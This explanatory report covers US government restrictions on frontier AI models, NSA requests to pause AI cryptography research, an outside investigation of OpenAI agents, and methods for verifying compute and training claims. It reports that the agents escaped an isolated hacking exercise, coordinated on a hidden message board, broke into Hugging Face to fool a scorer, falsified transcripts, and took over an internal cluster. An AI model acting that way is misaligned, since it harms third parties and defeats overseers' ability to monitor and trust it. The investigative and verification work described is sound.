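Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, even inside the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everybody because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

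Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable's safeguards. Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers.

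### How an export rule can reach a model offered at home

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such letters take effect without public rule-making. Commerce has regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

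The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The second, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but Commerce applied it to foreigners from every country, including Canada.

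The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can require a licence. If letting someone use a chatbot is also a release of technology, the rule covers foreign users in the United States. Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users in the country, so in practice the rule covered those users too.

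Commerce would have had trouble defending this in court. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

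The Commerce Department might answer that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its replies. The Harvard essay responds that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. So the rule has not treated something as a release of technology just because someone could extract the technology with a lot of work.

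Narrower controls would be easier to justify. Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. The Commerce Department could require a licence before a foreign employee handled them, which would disrupt research much more than it would disrupt customers. He also thinks that particular answers from a model, such as those that would enable a cyberattack, might count as technology.

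### Eighteen days of negotiation

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order, and that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had followed the public notice procedure in the export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

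On 26 June Commerce let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but refused harmless coding requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models became available again the next day, though only approved organisations could use Mythos.

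In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with officials on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered officials expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. The dispute therefore probably gave officials a better view of Anthropic's future models.

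Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June but dropped the case when access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No court has therefore decided whether the order was lawful.

### Is this licensing?

Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days earlier, yet the letter required a licence. But one emergency order does not amount to a licensing system, and the administration can reply that it used an existing export law against a specific danger. A senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had made this necessary (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

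But officials have since treated the order as a warning to other companies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said the law did not require it. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By mid-July the government was also choosing who could use the two companies' restricted models, CNBC's sources said (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

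Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that this is the worst form of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without an agreed threshold. Much of the disagreement is about procedure, since Anthropic does not oppose government power to block unsafe models but wants Congress to create it, with a transparent process.

The government may have stopped other models too. On 6 December Axios reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, occasionally slowing them down (VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). The article does not name the models, their developers or the legal grounds. The models could include Fable and Mythos, or they could all be unknown to the public. The article also does not say whether the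 developers could keep using them internally, as Anthropic's American staff could under the June letter.

### The NSA's requests to pause

The NSA's requests concerned the research itself. According to VandeHei, private talks between the administration and the laboratories began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The laboratories had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

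The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI some weeks earlier to halt this work and to confine any further research to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The sequence differs somewhat by company:

- Anthropic published a separate finding on 30 November, a method by which quantum computers might attack some of the newer "post-quantum" encryption. This was apparently after the NSA's request, so the pause may not have covered that work, or Anthropic may have finished it earlier.
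- OpenAI published no comparable finding before its joint statement with Anthropic on 5 December.
- Google reported less progress. Axios describes a request to "the labs" in general, which may or may not include Google, and Google did not sign the joint statement.

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption, citing discoveries by AI companies. The NSA and two other government bodies added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery.

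The two companies disclosed in the joint statement, published on OpenAI's website, that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption now used on the internet. They had reported these weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and restricted access to the findings. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

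The statement does not mention a pause. AFP took the statement as apparent confirmation that the companies are still testing encryption (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026)). This may be right, but the sentence AFP quotes is a general argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries, not a description of what either company is doing now. Axios could not establish whether all the laboratories had paused.

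Neither Axios nor AFP cites any law behind the request or any penalty for refusing it, so it was probably not binding. But Anthropic, at least, had recent experience of what might happen if it refused.

A formal arrangement could go further and require security clearances for the small teams and let the NSA see their findings first. That would change the legal position considerably, because under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or has someone produce for it. This normally excludes a private laboratory's own mathematics. The criminal penalties for revealing classified work on codes would therefore probably apply only if the laboratory first agreed to a classified contract.

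### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order a private inventor to keep an invention secret. In 1977 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. In April 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, ordered him to keep it secret. His university protested, and the government lifted the order about two months later.

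The order's legal basis was the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it. Inventors can claim compensation if they obey, but knowingly breaking an order can lead to up to two years in prison and the loss of any right to the patent. About 6,000 orders were in force in 2022.

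The Act would be of little use against the hypothetical laboratory, because it depends on a patent application. Mathematical methods are not patentable in themselves, and a laboratory that wants to keep one secret has no reason to describe it to the Patent Office. Even when a secrecy order is issued, it forbids only disclosure, so Davida could have continued improving his device.

The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out. Congress has never passed an equivalent law for cryptography.

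### Requests that worked and requests that failed

After the Davida affair embarrassed the NSA, its director, Bobby Inman, tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, but they could ignore the agency's advice, and the NSA had no way to stop the others from publishing.

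Requests to companies had mixed results. In 1974 IBM researchers designing a national encryption standard discovered a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the standard against it and, after consulting the NSA, kept it secret. The attack stayed secret until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two academics in Israel, discovered it independently and published it around 1990. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, and the company held it back. But copies had already circulated, and the programmer John Gilmore posted one on the internet.

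IBM's silence shows that a company can keep a code-breaking method secret for well over a decade. The secrecy also protected the public, because the standard was already resistant to the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, found weaknesses in encryption that people still use, and they did so separately within months of each other.

### Code as speech

In the 1990s the government used export controls to restrict the publication of encryption software. Officials told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued, and in 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, two to one. It held that source code can be speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a ban on speech before it happens). It said the rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadlines and did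 not provide adequate review by a judge.

The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the decision in order to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, but the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

If the NSA tried to forbid a laboratory to publish a new attack on encryption, the laboratory could make much the same argument as Bernstein did. The government would probably have a better answer than it had in his case, since a working attack is more dangerous than a program that protects messages. An order not to run certain experiments would be harder to challenge as a restriction on speech, because it would also restrict what the laboratory does with its computers. But the government would need a law authorising the order, and export controls cover the transfer of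 technology, not research by Americans in their own office.

### For and against a pause

Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei. Upgrading to new encryption would not entirely solve this problem, because foreign agencies already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and a stolen method could still decrypt those. The risk is a strong argument for guarding the findings closely but a weaker one for stopping the research, since a pause does not protect what a laboratory has already found.

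OpenAI and Anthropic argue that foreign laboratories also do this research, and that defenders need time to act on weaknesses. Cryptographers trust a code because many people have tried to break it and failed. If American laboratories stopped trying, a foreign one might find the next weakness and tell nobody. The NSA could reply that it has its own code-breakers, and that a small team with security clearances could continue the most important work. Outsiders would then have to trust the NSA to warn them about weaknesses.

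Some people distrust the NSA because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that it had pushed a flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, into an official standard. In Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, predicts that AI will expose more such back doors. In 2015 the House voted 383–43 for his ban on spending money to consult the NSA about altering encryption standards, but the final bill left it out. The NSA's warning of 2 December told people to abandon the vulnerable encryption, which is evidence against the worst suspicions about the agency. But the NSA learned of the progress well before the public did, and if it saw every new finding first, it would regularly have time to exploit weaknesses before anyone else could fix them.

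VandeHei considers the government's handling smart and proactive, even though he compares it to a secret regulatory regime. Because of the secrecy, a smaller laboratory can't tell whether the NSA would want it to pause too, and a judge can't review a request whose terms nobody has published. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, similarly complained in July that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

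### How would the NSA know that a laboratory had paused?

The government would first have to define what the pause covers. OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses while testing what unreleased models could do. A pause that allowed such tests would allow further discoveries, but without them neither the laboratory nor the NSA would know whether a new model could break encryption.

If a small team stayed in contact with the NSA, the agency could easily follow part of the work. It could ask for the team's transcripts, question its members and test whether the safeguards on internal models prevented them from trying to break a code. But this would reveal little about anyone outside the team. Three mathematicians elsewhere in the building could continue the research with a version of the model without safeguards, and their use of computing would not reveal what they were doing.

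The law would not help much either. Ignoring the request is not a crime, so it would not justify a search warrant, and an employee who told the NSA that the work was continuing would probably have no whistleblower protection.

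## What did outside investigators learn when OpenAI let them in?

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI let three outside researchers into its San Francisco offices to investigate why its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The researchers represented METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI. They had no legal powers, but they published an unusually detailed account of what they could and couldn't see.

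OpenAI had been using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It meant to keep the agents offline and separate from each other, but they found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 10 and 13 July, hundreds of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. The agents were looking for a way to cheat on the exercises, many of which were impossible.

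### Three guests and seven questions

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigators' access to OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood took part as METR's contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, on 29–31 July, 5–6 August and 15–16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. According to The Indian Express, they could study the agents' logs only inside the offices.

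OpenAI set the period under investigation at 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything it supplied came from the last week of that. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the exercises themselves encourage the misbehaviour?

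OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well the company had investigated itself. Shortly before, METR had argued that a proper investigation should cover the first two.

The outside researchers interviewed nine OpenAI employees. They could ask for data but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, so they could read what the agents had done but not test whether the model would do it again in other circumstances. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

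The researchers were free to describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report, and the two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each removal. The researchers stated at the top of the report that, apart from the marked cases, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The company cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version.

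### Why they went back twice

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts it had selected and part of the message board the agents had used. When the researchers asked for more, they received about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the board, with 1.2 million entries, but the copy arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts. OpenAI invited them back to clear this up.

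OpenAI had searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. To find out how much the search had missed, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

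Before the second visit, OpenAI had decided that assembling a fuller set of transcripts would take too long. After the test, it assembled one within days. It had good reason to, since the alternative was a published report that most of the relevant records were missing. This time it supplied the ExploitGym transcripts from 7–13 July that mentioned the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The researchers sampled another 100 messages and traced 99 to an agent in the set. Because some transcripts had gaps, the researchers estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

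Any investigator could use this method to check a company's selection against a second record, but in this case OpenAI supplied both. It copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the server that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or altered messages before the copy was made, but could not rule it out.

The extra visits changed the findings considerably. The researchers first thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of some project. They learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name and that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts.

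### How the findings compare with OpenAI's account

METR and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI said the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had earlier counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. These figures are compatible, but they measure different things, so none of them confirms another.

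The accounts differ more on why the agents broke into Hugging Face. The explanation in July was that they wanted to steal the answers to the exercises. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers before the attack. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to reject an answer obtained by cheating, and that they broke in mainly to find clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted the answers.

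OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, explains that many agents kept attacking because of the imagined check, days after they had the right answer. An official who read only the technical report would get a partly outdated explanation.

OpenAI's disclosures also came in stages. It announced its part in the break-in on 21 July and described the message board at a security conference on 5 August. In the August reports it added that an internal team had seen an agent using such a board in late May. OpenAI still did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR describes them only in general terms.

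METR's researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming it was outside their scope. They also had to take OpenAI's word for several facts, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July, a period from which they saw only one transcript.

### Falsified transcripts

The agents at OpenAI found a way to run one command while showing a different one in the transcript, which an investigator would normally trust as a record of what an agent did. In one of the agents' tests, the transcript shows a command to print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST".

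Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The true number is probably higher, because their search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had set up the board. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious experiments. They doubted there were much more ambitious ones, because they would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate skill as well. However, the most successful falsifications would leave no evidence. The agents' written reasoning was almost always about fooling the automated scorer and very rarely about fooling people.

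OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but METR reports finding altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both can be true only if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received, or if OpenAI had not observed the cases METR found. Neither report establishes which explanation is correct, and nobody was responsible for reconciling them. An investigator with more time could have asked for both records and compared them.

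### Using the suspect to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. If the average was three million, one person working full time would need about 90 years to read them all. The researchers had six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that powered the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack, for most of the reading. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones.

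The model made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. It left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check and often didn't emphasise the most important findings.

A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis was too favourable to the agents. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had the model review the episode again, it wrote that the first summary might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was above all "very credulous".

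The researchers did not catch the model lying, but admitted that they might not have noticed if it had. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change with future models. An obvious precaution would be to have another company's model read the same transcripts. Readers on the forum LessWrong asked whether OpenAI had allowed this, but METR's report doesn't say. OpenAI could understandably have objected to sending the transcripts to a competitor's servers, but it could have run a model with public weights on its own computers.

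### Who was in control?

The strongest complaint is that METR could not examine events after 13 July. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a cluster inside OpenAI. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The Indian Express that this was probably more important than the Hugging Face attack for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the causes. OpenAI said it chose the cutoff because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. This makes sense for a study of that attack, but it left the public with only OpenAI's account of the rest.

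Another objection is that investigators who want to be invited back can't be fully independent. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* pointed out that OpenAI could edit the report, withdraw access and leave METR out of the next investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, guaranteed by law if necessary.

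METR's researchers concede part of this in a footnote, acknowledging that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in and that this influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and providing more data than it had first agreed to. OpenAI called the work "an important precedent for the industry" and promised to use what it had learned to support future investigations better.

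The published report is unflattering to OpenAI, which suggests that the company did not use its redactions to hide METR's worst findings. OpenAI's control over the dates and questions probably limited the report more than the redactions did, because the researchers could not report on events they had no permission to study.

### The terms of other reviews

METR had negotiated somewhat better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for several weeks. Each company received a private report and could withhold any of its non-public evidence from publication, but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s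 first Frontier Risk Report*. METR suggests repeating such reviews periodically, which would allow them to cover models that a company never releases.

In the embedded review of 21 July to 11 August, outsiders got deeper access but could publish less. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its agents. The two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them and they had to use company devices that stayed in the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the public received only a broad summary.

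OpenAI could redact the summary too, and the reviewers could not disclose the redacted material on their own. The company told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its public products, but they had not verified this. The reviewers explained that the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in the Hugging Face case, because a full account of the flaws could have helped someone exploit them.

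In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of that promise. Apollo Research, one of the four, is to have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

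### What a subpoena could have added

A government official would have had trouble moving as quickly as the outside investigators did. They arrived eight days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack and almost four weeks before Alabama announced its subpoena. OpenAI's engineers assembled data for them and raised the limit on how fast they could process it from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A company has little reason to give that much help when it is answering a subpoena.

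But an official could have investigated OpenAI's conduct, which the outside investigators had agreed not to assess. OpenAI acknowledges that its security staff traced an alert on 27 June to agents that were using the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began about two weeks later. The official could have subpoenaed the emails and incident records behind that decision and required the employees who made it to testify under oath.

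An official could also have demanded the transcripts from 13–19 July, along with older messages. OpenAI told METR that switching to a new server on 6 July had erased the board. But OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had preserved the old server's storage on 5 July. That storage may still contain weeks of messages that METR never saw.

The model still exists in encrypted form. Officials could have ordered OpenAI to keep it and perhaps to hand over a copy, though they would have needed a secure cluster and specialists to run it. They could also have demanded METR's successive private drafts from OpenAI or from METR, which the FTC has since drawn into its investigation. Comparing the drafts with the published version would have shown them what OpenAI removed and what the researchers rewrote after its comments.

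Finally, officials could have sought evidence from companies that OpenAI does not control. Hugging Face has its own logs of the attack, which agents at OpenAI would have found harder to falsify after Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI investigate and probably has notes. OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as assisting its outside lawyers, so it might argue that those notes are confidential legal work. A court rejected a similar argument by Capital One about Mandiant's report on the bank's 2019 breach.

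## Which technical claims can be checked, and how?

METR could test OpenAI's selection of transcripts because it could compare them with a second record, the agents' message board. Officials can check many of a laboratory's technical claims in a similar way, by comparing them with chips, electricity use, saved files or a model's behaviour. Verification means checking a claim against evidence that the person making it could not easily have faked. It works fairly well for a large training run that the laboratory has declared, but much less well for three mathematicians using a general-purpose model.

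### How much computing the laboratory used

An official would probably start with an inventory of the laboratory's chips, listed by serial number and location. The official could compare it with suppliers' invoices and visit a random sample of racks to see whether the chips were there. Power records provide another check on the inventory. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need at most 70 megawatts, plus a good deal for cooling and other equipment. If the inventory listed 100,000 H100s but the meter showed 300 megawatts, the inventory would probably be incomplete.

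Suppose one of the imaginary laboratory's clusters has 100,000 H100s, and the official wants to know how much work it could have done in 90 days. Each chip can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). In training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so 40% of the maximum is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days are about 7.78 × 10^6 seconds, so the cluster could have performed

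100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The laboratory says that in this time the cluster trained one model, with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 15 trillion tokens of text. A common rule puts the computing for a training run at about 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model needs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. It then has to work out how to adjust the parameters. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the cost of this second step at about twice that of the first, which makes six operations in all. The declared run therefore needed

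6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

or about 12% of what the cluster could have done. The other 88% would be enough for a secret run more than seven times as large.

This gap proves nothing by itself. Besides serving customers and staff, the cluster may have been generating training data for other models or sitting idle. Some training runs fail and engineers have to start again, and experiments can also use a lot of computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop, but adds that researchers need far more computing to test whether an idea works at full scale.

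The 40% utilisation figure is also uncertain. If the chips achieved only 35%, the cluster's total would fall by 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the whole declared run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists better utilisation estimates among the unsolved research problems. The official would therefore need the laboratory to explain the gap with records. The cluster's scheduling software logs which chips each job ran on and when, and customers' bills should roughly match the computing the laboratory says it used for them.

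Even if the account balanced, it would not rule out code-breaking. Using a model takes about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOP, because the model makes predictions without updating its parameters. If the three mathematicians had the 400-billion-parameter model generate ten billion tokens, they would use 8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.003% of the cluster's total.

### Meters that recognise training

Electricity use can also show what kind of work chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips switch in step between calculating and exchanging results, about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Chips that process customers' requests have no common rhythm.

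*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this rhythm that needs only two power readings a second. In five-minute recordings, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. That would mean about three false alarms a day, so an official would do better to judge longer periods. Over a full day, the detector caught at least 87% of even the best-disguised runs, with far fewer false alarms. In small experiments, operators who disguised a run also needed 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model. But the power readings were simulated, and the detector also reacts to other machinery with a similar rhythm.

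Two other tests used real chips. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and power draw, once a second. Their software used these readings to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 43–87% for the hardest disguised cases. The laboratory controls its own chips, so an official who relied on these readings would need some protection against the laboratory falsifying them.

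A sensor clamped to a power cable avoids that problem. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted one to a single H200, a successor to the H100, and trained a detector to recognize the declared work and flag anything else. It caught all 188 bursts of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, sensors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could manage these by looking for simultaneous alarms on many chips, since a large training run would set off thousands.

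The method also depends on an accurate sample of the declared work. If the laboratory secretly trained a model while inspectors were recording the sample, the detector could later miss hidden training. Inspectors can run their own training job to test whether the detector flags it, but this exposes only some faulty samples.

These meters could help an official check that the laboratory had only one training run under way. They would not reveal the code-breaking, which involves no training.

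### What the laboratory trained

To check what went into a training run, an inspector needs records that the laboratory could not have made up afterwards. Engineers already save snapshots of the weights, and a cryptographic hash can show that a snapshot existed on a certain date. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can work out the file from the hash. If the laboratory gave an official the hash of each week's snapshot, the official would learn nothing about the model but would notice if the laboratory later swapped a snapshot for another.

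Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check a laboratory's claims about how it trained a model. At random moments, each chip would record a hash of whatever part of a model was in its memory. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. The laboratory would then have to produce training records that explained every hash.

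Inspectors would need to check relatively few chips to catch the largest training runs. Shavit calculated that for an owner with 100,000 chips, about 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days of its end. This assumes that each chip records a hash every ten days on average. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,000 inspections a year. The chips would also need special built-in software, and many older chips lack the security features to support it.

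The inspector must then establish that the training records are true. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, suggested a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the laboratory commits itself to the order of the data and to the random numbers that set the model's starting weights. This makes it much harder to invent a second history that ends in the same model.
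2. During training, it keeps the data, the settings and a series of snapshots.
3. Afterwards, the inspector picks a few stretches of the run, trains the model again from the snapshot at the start of each stretch, and compares the result with the next snapshot.
4. The inspector checks the other stretches with a cheaper test, based on what the model has memorised.

The memorisation test works because a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. For a piece of declared text, the inspector calculates

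memorisation = average error on text the model has never seen − error on the declared text.

This number is normally highest in the snapshot saved just after the model trained on that text, then slowly declines as the model forgets. If there is no such peak, the laboratory probably trained the model on something else.

Choi and colleagues found that the checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computing used in the original run. For the imaginary laboratory's declared run, that would take about two weeks on 1,000 H100s. An official without such a cluster would have to borrow one, perhaps from the laboratory under investigation.

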